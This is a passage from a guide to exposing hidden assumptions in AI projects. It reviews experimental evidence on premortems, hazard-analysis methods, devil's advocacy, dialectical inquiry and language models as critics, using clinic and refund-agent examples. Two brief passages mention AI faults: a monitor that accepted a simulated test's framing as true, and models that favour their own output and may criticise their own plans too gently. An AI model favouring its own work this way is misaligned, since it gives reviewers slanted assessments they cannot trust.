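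The 1989 result supports only the second step of the procedure. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins made a broader comparison in 2010, described in an abstract for ISCRAM, a conference on information systems for crisis management. They gave 178 people a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic and divided them into five groups. One group carried out a premortem, one critiqued the plan, one listed its pros and cons, one listed only its cons, and one served as a baseline. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than any other method, and Collins puts its effect at about twice that of either kind of list. When participants then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

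*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a plan for a university's response to a security breach. Confidence fell more among students who imagined that the plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (p = 0.024). In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and the effect on confidence did not differ significantly between the two. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

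Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident before. Neither experiment could show that they were, because nobody carried out the flu plan or the security plan to see whether it worked. A team that has become less confident may also be worried about the wrong things. A developer who wants to know whether premortems expose false assumptions therefore needs studies that examine people's reasons for expecting a plan to fail.

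The best of these is an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They trained 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in either brainstorming or the premortem and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Senior academics who didn't know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

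The scenario came from a real project, so the judges could also check whether teams named the risks that its planners had missed. The premortem teams did so more often. That makes this experiment as close as any to a test of whether a premortem exposes hidden assumptions. But 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, and all of them worked on one plan. In the abstract of the dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop writes that the premortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it wasn't superior in all of them. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start while the premortem teams first wrote alone, the silent writing might also explain part of the difference.

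Only one of these experiments measured how well people carried out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 student cadets at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual planning method for the rest. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors, fixated less on a single approach and took no longer overall. The results held when the experiment grew to 52 cadets. But a team in a field challenge learns within minutes whether its plan worked, while an AI company may not learn for months that its plan has failed.

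Two follow-up experiments compared the premortem with imagining the worst case. In one, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions people gave, although the kinds differed. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who used the premortem gave more reasons. Treating the failure as certain may help more with an unfamiliar plan, but two experiments with different tasks aren't enough to establish that. A team that already holds worst-case sessions has no strong reason to replace them with premortems.

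*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports some of the least favorable evidence, from three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. They became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined doing well, but they were also more likely to blame the bad result on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

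These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a team discussing a shared plan may behave differently. An outside cause can also be a useful entry in a register. "The courier went on strike" points to an assumption about couriers, and the team can prepare for that assumption to fail. But a list dominated by outside causes could omit the team's own failures, such as "We never tested the thing we said we had tested." A facilitator could ask everyone to include at least one cause that the team controls. Nobody seems to have tested this remedy, but it would take little effort.

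Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Veinott conducted the 2010 experiment with the inventor of the technique, co-wrote the student experiments and facilitated the sessions about the library tablet. Replications by people with less stake in the method would be worth more than another study from the same group, though this is no reason to dismiss the existing results. *Premortem Tool* (2018), a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, promises that the exercise will "uncover hidden assumptions". The torpedo experiment offers some support for that claim, but the rest of the evidence mostly concerns how many reasons people think of and how confident they feel.

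### Guide words from hazard analysis

A premortem depends on what its participants already know. Bettin and colleagues warn that it can't guarantee finding every risk and suggest combining it with an existing list of risks. Safety engineers have more systematic ways to find what a team might overlook. The other exercises have far less experimental support than the premortem, and for several the evidence is mainly reports from people who have used them.

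Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find dangerous conditions in industrial plants. They state what each part of a system should do, then apply a standard set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late", to identify possible deviations. For example, applying "more" to the flow in a pipe suggests that too much liquid could move through it. The engineers then ask what could cause this and what would follow.

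The same procedure works on software. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to read patients' messages and pass the urgent ones to a nurse. This example applies the guide word "late" to one of the system's functions.

| Step | Answer |
|---|---|
| Function | Alert the nurse on duty to an urgent message |
| Intention | The nurse sees the alert within five minutes |
| Guide word | Late |
| Deviation | The nurse sees the alert after an hour |
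| Possible causes | The system reads messages once an hour at night; the nurse's phone silences alerts; the patient mentions chest pain only in a second message |
| Consequence | A patient with a heart attack waits for a reply |
| Hidden assumption | Patients in an emergency will phone instead of writing |
| Test | Search last year's messages for emergencies, and send a staged urgent message at 3 a.m. on a Sunday |

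The designers may have chosen hourly processing to save money, which was reasonable if no emergency ever arrived in writing. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the model could classify every message correctly and the alert could still arrive an hour late. The guide word led to the assumption because it drew attention to the alert's timing, which nobody had thought of as part of the AI.

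HAZOP can take a long time because the team has to consider every guide word for every function, even though many of the combinations are meaningless or trivial. Ten functions and eight guide words make 80 questions. The clinic could begin with the few functions whose failure would hurt someone.

*HCI HAZOP*, from Open Lab, a research group at Newcastle University, adapts the method to harms that people experience when they use technology. It adds new descriptions of the guide words and new kinds of diagram. It is also meant to get analysts to treat people as participants who influence the system and feel its effects, rather than merely as sources of error. At the clinic, analysts would ask why a nurse silences alerts. If the system sends 40 false alarms each night, it is badly designed and silencing them is sensible.

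Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, takes a different route. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. They examine each control action in four ways:

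| Question about the control action | Answer for the clinic |
|---|---|
| What if the controller doesn't take it? | The nurse never learns of an urgent message |
| What if the controller takes it when it shouldn't? | False alarms bury the real ones |
| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The nurse reads a minor message before an urgent one |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The alert stops before anyone has read it |

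The analysts then look for an explanation of each unsafe action, often in the controller's picture of the process. In the last row, the software might stop the alert once the phone has received it, because its designers assumed that a delivered alert has been read. STPA is well suited to finding hidden assumptions because every controller, human or automated, acts on a picture of the world that may be wrong. But it requires a fairly complete diagram of the system, which an early project won't have.

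A third engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, starts with the components and lists the ways each can fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI by matching failures with their causes, the signals that would reveal them and the controls that could limit the damage. The causes it lists include changes to the documents that a model retrieves, an interface that changes without warning, and staff who don't know whom to tell about a problem. A team can use such a list to consider problems outside its expertise. Bettin and colleagues note that the original method is impractical at an early stage, when some components are still unknown, and that it never became common in ordinary software development.

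Industrial engineers have used guide words for decades, which is better evidence than a few enthusiastic comments. But an engineer who finds a hazard with HAZOP can't tell whether an hour of unprompted thought would have found it too. An experiment like the torpedo study could test this for AI systems if the researchers started with a real failure whose cause they knew.

### Hats, scenarios and games

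Edward de Bono's six thinking hats divide a discussion by type of thought. Everyone wears the same imaginary hat at the same time. The white hat is for known and missing information, the red for feelings, the black for dangers, the yellow for benefits, the green for new ideas and the blue for managing the discussion. A team looking for hidden assumptions would get most from the white and black hats. The red hat may also help, because an engineer can say "I don't trust these labels" before being able to explain why.

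The black hat has the same social purpose as a premortem. It makes criticism everybody's job for ten minutes, so the person who criticises isn't being difficult. But it doesn't start by declaring that the plan has failed, so people discuss what could go wrong with a plan they probably expect to work. A group with only an hour would do better to run a premortem, which at least has experimental support.

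Scenario writing is slower than a premortem. The team picks two or three uncertain developments that could affect its plan, combines them into several different futures, and writes a short account of each. It then checks which parts of the plan would fail in each future. Shell's planners did something similar when they asked what might lead to political change in the Soviet Union.

The clinic might choose two questions: whether it will still have a nurse on duty at night next year, and whether patients will still write their own messages. In one of the resulting futures, most patients ask a personal AI assistant to contact the clinic for them. The assistants write calm, well-organised paragraphs, and the clinic's system no longer recognises urgency because it learned from frightened people typing on their phones. Few teams would write "Patients type their own messages" on a register unprompted,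 because until recently it would have seemed too obvious to mention. A vivid story can also mislead people into treating a future as likely because they can picture it. Writing several incompatible stories reduces that danger a little.

In Judgment Call, a card game that Microsoft researchers published in 2019, players draw cards that assign them a stakeholder, an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy, and a star rating. Each player writes a review of the product as that stakeholder might, and the group then discusses the reviews. Someone who draws "night nurse", "reliability" and one star has to invent a bad experience for someone the designers may never have met. Like the declared failure in a premortem, the low rating is useful because the player no longer has to decide whether anything went wrong.

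The game answers one of Boyarskaya and colleagues' complaints about impact statements, because at least one player has to think about people other than the customer. But the players are still guessing. An engineer who writes as a night nurse will describe an engineer's idea of a night shift, and the team may finish the game believing it has consulted nurses. Boyarskaya and colleagues insist on including the people a system may affect, and the team would probably learn as much from a ten-minute conversation with an actual nurse as from several rounds of the game.

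### Harms suggested by language models

Language models can generate any number of prompts for imagining failure. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that use language models this way. AHA! takes a description of how a company intends to use an AI system and generates examples of harm to different stakeholders. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act.

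While a developer is still writing the prompt for a new application, Farsight finds reports of similar past incidents. It compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so it can find a relevant report even if the wording is different. It also generates possible uses, stakeholders and harms, which the developer can explore and edit. *RiskLens* adds a way to rank past incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-facing attributes match the product's. For the clinic, an incident at a telephone helpline might be more relevant than one involving medical images, although both concern health.

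Unlike imagined failures, past incidents can't be dismissed as far-fetched, but they are a poor guide to failures that have never happened. A model that invents harms can go further, but it relies on the developer's description of the system and may treat the description's assumptions as true, as Anthropic's monitor did with the simulated test. If a developer writes that "a nurse reviews all urgent messages", the model may produce 50 imaginative harms that all assume a nurse does. It would make sense to delete such statements from the description first, or to ask the model separately what would follow if each were false.

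*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare* (2025) illustrates how difficult it is to measure whether these tools improve people's thinking. In the study, 45 people filled in a form describing a healthcare AI system's intended use, benefits and possible harms, under one of three conditions. Some first read short stories about benefits and harms, and others discussed such stories with simulated experts. Two annotators then sorted the answers into types, but they agreed only moderately. Their Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.44 for harms and 0.40 for benefits. If annotators often disagree about which type of harm a sentence describes, a small difference between groups in the variety of their answers is weak evidence that the stories had an effect. Even a clear difference would show only that stories help people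 list harms, and their lists could still omit the most important assumption.

The tools may also reach the wrong people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) concerns developers who take little interest in responsible AI, the practice of designing AI systems to avoid harm. It raises the plausible suspicion that existing tools work better for developers who already care about the subject. Someone who believes a model is harmless has no reason to open a program that lists its harms, and that belief may be the assumption the team needs to examine. A manager can avoid this problem by making the exercise part of every launch, as a premortem usually is when a leader calls the meeting.

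Teams that use a model should probably write their own lists first, and can then use the model's list to fill the gaps. Otherwise the model's suggestions may limit the discussion, much as a checklist does.

### What teams do with the list

Finding a reason for failure is often easier than acting on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, as they made video games over a year. In premortems near the start, the teams named an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. They often worried that their games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines, but surprisingly few teams revised their plans to make the games simpler.

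Perhaps the teams thought they could manage the complexity, or had become attached to their levels. Either way, they had identified the problem in the premortem and left the plan much the same. An AI team might write "We released before we had finished testing" and still keep the release date. Every serious item on the list therefore needs an owner and a decision, even if the decision is to accept the risk. Klein leaves the revision to the project manager, who is also the person most likely to be committed to the existing plan, so somebody else should check what the manager did with the list.

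People can also misuse the results. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommend the technique for American defence strategy. Miller led an outside team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and they write that the team learned something new from a premortem every time. This is a testimonial from people who like the method, and "something new" could be minor. Their warnings are more informative. They write that an opponent of a strategy can tell the secretary of defence that a group found a dozen major flaws in an hour, and that somebody may leak the list to the press or to Congress. Participants may also weaken a plan by trying in vain to remove every risk, although a plan with very little risk may have very little benefit.

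To avoid these problems, Miller and Rosenblum held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. AI companies have similar reasons for caution, since a lawyer could produce a list of imagined failures in court after an accident. But without a record, the team can't reread its reasons three months later, and nobody outside the room can check that the meeting took place. A reasonable compromise is to record each reason and the decision about it on the day, but not who suggested it, so that people can still speak frankly.

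## Assigning someone to argue against the plan

In a premortem, everyone criticises the plan for an hour and then goes back to building it. An organisation can also appoint one person as devil's advocate, whose job is to criticise the plan whatever they believe about it. Dialectical inquiry goes further by having a second group build a rival plan from opposite assumptions and debate the first group.

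The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to look for everything discreditable about a candidate for sainthood. It abolished the post in 1983, according to the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth's account in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). CIA director William Colby proposed a similar role for American intelligence after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, according to *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*.

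Clearer Moves' *Structured Dissent* describes an imaginary meeting where someone asks for objections to the chief executive's strategy and nobody speaks, although three people in the room have serious reservations. Someone assigned to argue against the strategy has less reason to keep quiet. Sunstein and Hastie, in *Creating contrarian teams*, point out that the role protects its holder from the pressure to agree, because the group asked for disagreement. It also removes the temptation to stay silent because everyone else must know better.

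### What a devil's advocate does

In the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, a manager proposes a plan and an appointed critic searches it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies. The critic then writes a report or confronts the manager in a meeting while the decision-makers watch. An organisation still has several choices to make. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example wants to raise its refund agent's limit from $100 to $500.

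The shop's director should choose who argues against the plan, since the head of the refund project would be tempted to pick somebody agreeable. A good candidate understands refunds but gains nothing if the limit goes up, so an experienced warehouse employee might do. The engineer who built the agent would be less suitable because they would have to criticize a year of their own work, as would the engineer's trainee, who would have to criticize their boss's work.

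The advocate needs to see everything the director will see, including the assumption register and the raw results of any trial, because an advocate who gets only the slides can't challenge what they leave out. In the CIA's version of the technique, the advocate sets out the main judgment and its key assumptions, picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge, and checks whether the evidence for them is unreliable, incomplete or possibly deceptive. The shop's advocate might pick the assumption that customers will be as honest about large refunds as about small ones. The shop's records show that the agent has paid very few false claims, but it has never handled a claim above $100 on its own, so the records don't show how customers behave when they can talk it into paying more.

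The best time to object is after the plan is definite enough to attack but before the director has announced a preference, because people find it awkward to abandon a public position. If the advocate circulates the objections two days before the meeting, the project team has time to check them. At the meeting, the advocate should speak straight after the plan's sponsor, because an objection raised in the last five minutes will probably get only a brief answer.

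The group should reply in writing to each of the advocate's objections. It can change the plan, run a test or explain why the objection is wrong, and the director should judge whether the explanation is good enough. As a test, the shop could run the agent on last year's claims between $100 and $500, with some invented false ones mixed in. "We discussed this" isn't an adequate reply, because it doesn't show what the group did about the objection.

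The role should also pass from person to person. Colleagues soon learn what a permanent critic is going to say and stop listening, and the critic may become unpopular. Rotation gives more people practice at finding flaws in a plan. These reasons are plausible, and practitioners' guides such as Clearer Moves recommend rotating the role, but no experiment seems to have compared a rotating critic with a permanent one.

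### How dialectical inquiry works

Richard Mason, who also helped to develop the assumption-surfacing workshops described earlier, published a well-known study of dialectical inquiry in 1969. Knowledge Jump's *Dialectics Decision Making (Socratic Method)* gives a version of the procedure that a team can follow without a consultant:

1. State the problem clearly.
2. Produce two or more competing proposals.
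3. Identify the stated and unstated assumptions behind each proposal.
4. Divide into subgroups that examine the proposals and argue for them.
5. Meet again and choose one proposal, agree on a compromise or write a new proposal.

In the stricter form of the method, the rival proposal comes from reversing the assumptions behind the original. The shop's second group might produce this:

| Assumption behind the $500 limit | Opposite assumption | What the rival plan does about it |
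|---|---|---|
| Customers will be as honest about large refunds as about small ones | Larger sums will attract people who prepare their lies | Keeps the agent's limit at $100 |
| Deciding the larger claims takes up most of the employee's time | Looking up the order and the courier's records takes up most of it | Has the agent collect the records and leaves the decision to the employee |
| The bank can reverse a mistaken refund within a day | Money that has left the shop is gone | Holds every refund above $100 for 48 hours |

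The director can reject the rival plan and still learn from it. If collecting the records turns out to be the slow part, the shop can save most of the employee's time without letting the agent pay out $500.

The management researcher Richard Cosier thinks the fundamental difference between the two methods is that dialectical inquiry needs an alternative course of action, and he suggests that a devil's advocate might bring the same benefits without one. The University of Udine considers dialectical inquiry more balanced, because a devil's advocate tends to dwell on the negative. But dialectical inquiry takes more people and more time. It also needs opposite assumptions that somebody could believe, since a rival plan based on "Customers never ask for refunds" would waste the group's time.

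### Evidence that the methods help

Much of the favourable evidence comes from experiments in which groups work on a business strategy. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers over several sessions. Some groups used a devil's advocate, some used dialectical inquiry and some tried to reach a consensus. Groups using either of the first two methods made significantly better decisions than the consensus groups. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but were less willing to accept the group's decision. The researchers found no differences between those first two methods. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time, and members reacted more favourably.

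A group might do well only because it adopts the ideas of its cleverest member. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tested for this by comparing each group's work with what its members had produced individually. Consensus groups did not significantly improve on their average member. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than their best member, and groups using dialectical inquiry beat their best member on both recommendations and assumptions. This is one of the few experiments to score assumptions, so a team looking mainly for assumptions has a modest reason to prefer dialectical inquiry. But the comparison was between groups and individuals, and an assumption that scored well had not necessarily been hidden.

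Other experiments favour the devil's advocate. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with an advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or relying on an expert's recommendation. Groups that met by computer considered more solutions than those that met in person but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

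Researchers have argued for decades about which method is better. Schwenk's *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) statistically combined the results of earlier experiments and reached different conclusions from a previous review of the same studies. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) counts 52 studies in the 50 years after Mason's. It cites a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan as part of the evidence that both methods can improve decisions. Overall, it finds that laboratory experiments favour the devil's advocate, while case studies in organisations favour dialectical inquiry.

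Part of the explanation may be that many of the laboratory tests left out the debate. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), for example, people worked on a company's strategy after receiving a critique or a rival plan in writing or on videotape. Dialectical inquiry depends on argument, which neither format allows. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and questioned whether earlier experiments had tested the two methods properly.

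The organisational studies involved practising managers with real problems, but a company can't make the same decision twice, once with a rival plan and once without. Fjermestad also notes that managers led the process in the case studies, while leadership was not a factor in the experiments. A capable leader might have produced a good decision with either method.

Whether a team meets in person may also matter. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), Fjermestad compared dialectical inquiry with a consensus method among groups that worked together online, and found no difference in the quality of their decisions. A development team that argues mostly through comments on a shared document shouldn't assume that results from a meeting room apply to it.

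### Evidence that real dissenters do better

Nemeth doubts that assigning someone to disagree brings the benefits of disagreement. She and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test this in 1998, with an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health. Four people sat at one table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, in bands from $1–$75,000 to more than $525,000. Everyone started below $150,000.

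The messages that participants received were in fact written in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also wanted low compensation. The remaining person either agreed or argued for a high figure. Every dissenter made the same arguments, but in some groups these appeared to be the person's own opinion, while in others the experimenter had openly asked the person to play devil's advocate.

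Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the dissenter group did. This effect, which psychologists call bolstering, is roughly the opposite of what an organisation wants when it appoints an advocate.

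In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether the advocate failed because nobody knew what the advocate really thought. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with the dissenter or advocate typing from the same script each time. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions, and the advocate known to believe the argument did no better than the other advocates.

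In Nemeth's experiment, assigning someone to be devil's advocate cancelled the benefit of their dissent, even though they believed what they argued and the others knew it. Sunstein and Hastie conclude that a devil's advocate will work only if the person means it, but this result suggests that sincerity may not be enough. Nemeth thinks people treat a role as a performance and see little point in trying to change a performer's mind. If so, a manager who learns that an engineer has doubts about a plan should let the engineer raise them without an assigned role. Appointing the engineer as devil's advocate would give colleagues an excuse to discount the doubts.

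Nemeth and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by holding the arguments constant. This also removed the main reason for having an advocate, which is to find arguments that nobody would otherwise make. The warehouse employee's discovery that the agent has never handled a $400 claim would be just as true if the employee secretly favoured the higher limit. The participants' task also had no correct answer. Extra thoughts and solutions may help a group notice a false assumption, but neither experiment tested this.

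Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, reported a result similar to Nemeth's. They studied the common tendency to seek information that supports a choice already made. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real differences of preference did more than the advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information.

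Confidence accounted for an important part of this, presumably because people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to read the case against it. That also makes the premortem's effect on confidence look more useful, because a team that becomes less certain of its plan may be more willing to look at the evidence that would reveal a false assumption, even though it hasn't found one yet.

### Why the results conflict

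Two later experiments narrow the disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. As in the 2002 study, some groups agreed at the outset and others didn't, and some had a devil's advocate. The tendency to persist fell in groups that had both a real disagreement and an advocate, although persisting after a loss can sometimes be the right decision. The advocate's role may help people who already disagree to keep disagreeing.

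This is rather discouraging for a development team, because Greitemeyer and colleagues found the benefit in groups where somebody disagreed, and the team that most needs a devil's advocate is one in which everybody agrees.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found more encouraging results with hidden profiles, problems in which each member of a group holds a clue that the others lack and the group can identify the best option only by combining the clues. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. An advocate who keeps asking why the favoured option is the best may prompt the network engineer to mention something no one else knows. Groups with an advocate also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues caution that the benefit may shrink when the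 important information is harder to uncover, and they recommend the technique only for teams used to constructive criticism.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from the choice of comparison and measure:

| Experiment | What the devil's advocate was up against | What the researchers measured | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | Consensus and dialectical inquiry | Quality of decisions | The advocate and dialectical inquiry, equally |
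| Valacich and Schwenk | Dialectical inquiry and expert advice | Number of alternatives and quality of the choice | The advocate |
| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | Quality of decisions | The advocate |
| Nemeth and colleagues | A sincere dissenter with the same arguments | Number and quality of solutions | The sincere dissenter |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Real differences of preference | One-sided search for information | Real differences |

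An assigned advocate works better than ordinary discussion but worse than sincere disagreement. A manager has little need of an advocate if someone on the team already disagrees with the plan. When the team is unanimous, the manager can't order someone to disagree sincerely, so the relevant comparison is with ordinary discussion.

The results also depend on what the studies measured. An advocate could improve a decision by bringing out one decisive fact, even if nobody's thinking became more original. Nemeth's experiments couldn't have detected that, because all the advocate's facts were in the script. In studies that use a business case with an agreed best answer, a group may score well by finding an obvious flaw, but hidden assumptions are rarely obvious.

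### Giving the role to a language model

A language model has some advantages as a devil's advocate. It has no career to protect, it can read the whole register in seconds, and a team can use it for decisions too small to justify a day of someone's time. But everybody knows the model has been told to disagree, and Nemeth found the same problem with human devil's advocates.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested the idea with 48 people in Korea, split into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received part of the payment. Each group spent 20 minutes discussing which employee to promote and 20 minutes discussing which company to partner with. GPT-4o took part in one of the two discussions, where it summarised the emerging majority view and posted a counterargument after about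 every eight messages.

Participants rated the experience on seven-point scales. Satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89, both statistically significant increases. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak without being punished, rose from 5.38 to 5.65, and mental workload from 3.93 to 4.12, but neither change was significant. Some juniors said they felt less alone, although supporting outnumbered members is a matter of drawing out sincere dissent.

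These ratings measure how people felt about their decisions, and nobody checked whether the decisions were better. A group could be happier because it considered more options or because a lively machine made the discussion more entertaining. One senior found the model a useful trigger at first but "tended to ignore it" as the discussion went on. Another participant thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save the energy and decide without AI.

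In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of decisions. They recruited 414 people online and split them into 138 groups of three. Each group had to hire one of three candidates for a university post, and the right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the same four of each candidate's ten ratings, and each member saw two more that the others didn't. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew.

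In a third of the groups, people discussed the choice without help. In the others, a model followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or act as devil's advocate, either publicly or in private messages. One copy of GPT-5 scored each action from 0 to 100 for how useful it would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, another copy wrote the message. As devil's advocate, the model named the group's favourite and made a case for a rival in fewer than 75 words. It wasn't told which candidate was best and could use only ratings that members had mentioned.

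Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5 per cent) in both the public and private message conditions (p = 0.022 for each). This is a large improvement, but the devil's advocate may have contributed little to it. Nearly everybody received a summary, while only 56 per cent of people in the private condition and 76 per cent in the public one saw any message from the advocate. The model was also instructed to count each candidate's exceptional ratings in the summary, which provides most of the answer because the right candidate is the one with the highest count.

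Participants also rated the public version significantly higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, including satisfaction with its help. The difference was not significant on the eighth, which asked whether the model had raised useful alternatives or counterarguments (p = 0.057). Participants rated the discussion itself about the same with and without a model. Groups with a model also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages of agreement, which is hard to attribute to an advocate meant to interrupt agreement.

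Lee and colleagues tested the advocate by itself but measured only opinions. Córdova and colleagues measured accuracy, but they tested the advocate alongside the summaries. An experiment that gave some groups only the summaries and others both would be much more informative. Better models have also come out since the two studies, and they would probably write better objections, though people might still ignore them.

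Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias matters little in a hiring exercise where the model has no proposal of its own, but a model asked to argue against a plan it drafted may criticize it too gently. If people wrote the plan and a model wrote the rival, a model asked to compare them may prefer the rival even when it is worse. A team can reduce this risk by using a different model to argue against the plan and by leaving the final comparison to people.

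The model's objections may work best as suggestions for a human dissenter. The team could ask the model for ten objections, give each member the list privately and ask whether any of the objections seem right. A member who finds one convincing can then raise it as their own view. Nobody has shown that this produces the benefits of sincere dissent, but it addresses the reason Nemeth gives for the advocate's failure.

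### Getting some use out of the role

The evidence favours looking for a sincere dissenter before appointing someone to argue against the plan. The Catholic Church did something like this after it abolished its own devil's advocate. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects his criticism still led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, though she has no way of knowing.

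If nobody disagrees with the plan, a devil's advocate who has time to investigate is still better than an ordinary discussion. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth, the role's best-known critic, tells Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong. They must also answer questions about it. She considers this about as close to real dissent as an organisation can get without a dissenter, though that is her opinion of one firm. Several days of research can turn up facts, and a writer who finds enough of them may come to believe the memo's argument.

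Dialectical inquiry is worth the extra people when a decision is large and has a believable alternative. The shop might form two groups before letting an agent pay out $500 at a time, but not to settle the wording of a refund email. Sunstein and Hastie also argue that two or more assigned critics have more influence than one, which is one reason to use a red team.

The role of advocate should not rotate too often. Schweiger and colleagues found that practice improved both the decisions and people's reactions to the method, so someone who holds the role for only a week may never become good at it. Three or four decisions per person would be reasonable. The director should also tell the losing side how its objections affected the decision, since people in groups that use this method tend to be less willing to accept the result.

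The role can easily become a formality. Sunstein and Hastie observe that an assigned advocate has done the job even if the group refutes every argument, so the advocate has little incentive to win. Such an advocate may begin with "I'm only playing devil's advocate, but" and give up at the first reply. Other signs are easy to find in the paperwork: the advocate received the plan on the morning of the meeting, the plan's sponsor wrote all the replies that evening, and a year of objections has never led to a change or even a test. The objections may also be too general. Anyone could ask "Have we thought about the cost?" about any project, but only someone who had read the records could object that "The agent has never handled a claim above $100 on its own."

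## Getting people who really disagree to say so

An organisation appoints a devil's advocate when nobody seems to disagree with a plan, but sometimes a colleague does disagree and has decided not to say so. Structured dissent gives that colleague a way to object. Because nobody has to play a part, structured dissent avoids the main weakness Nemeth found in assigned dissent.

### Six rules

Suppose the clinic whose AI system sorts patients' messages wants the system to answer the non-urgent ones without a nurse. The director, the product manager, an engineer, a doctor and the night nurse will decide. They could follow six rules:

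1. Everyone writes a private judgment before the meeting. It gives the person's choice, the main reason for it and any relevant fact that the others may not know.
2. Everyone answers a numerical question anonymously. The facilitator asks how many of every 1,000 messages marked non-urgent will need a nurse the same day. The answers are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40. The average is 9.6, which is nobody's opinion, so the facilitator shows all five numbers.
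3. The most junior person speaks first and the director last. The nurse explains that patients often save their worst symptom for a second message.
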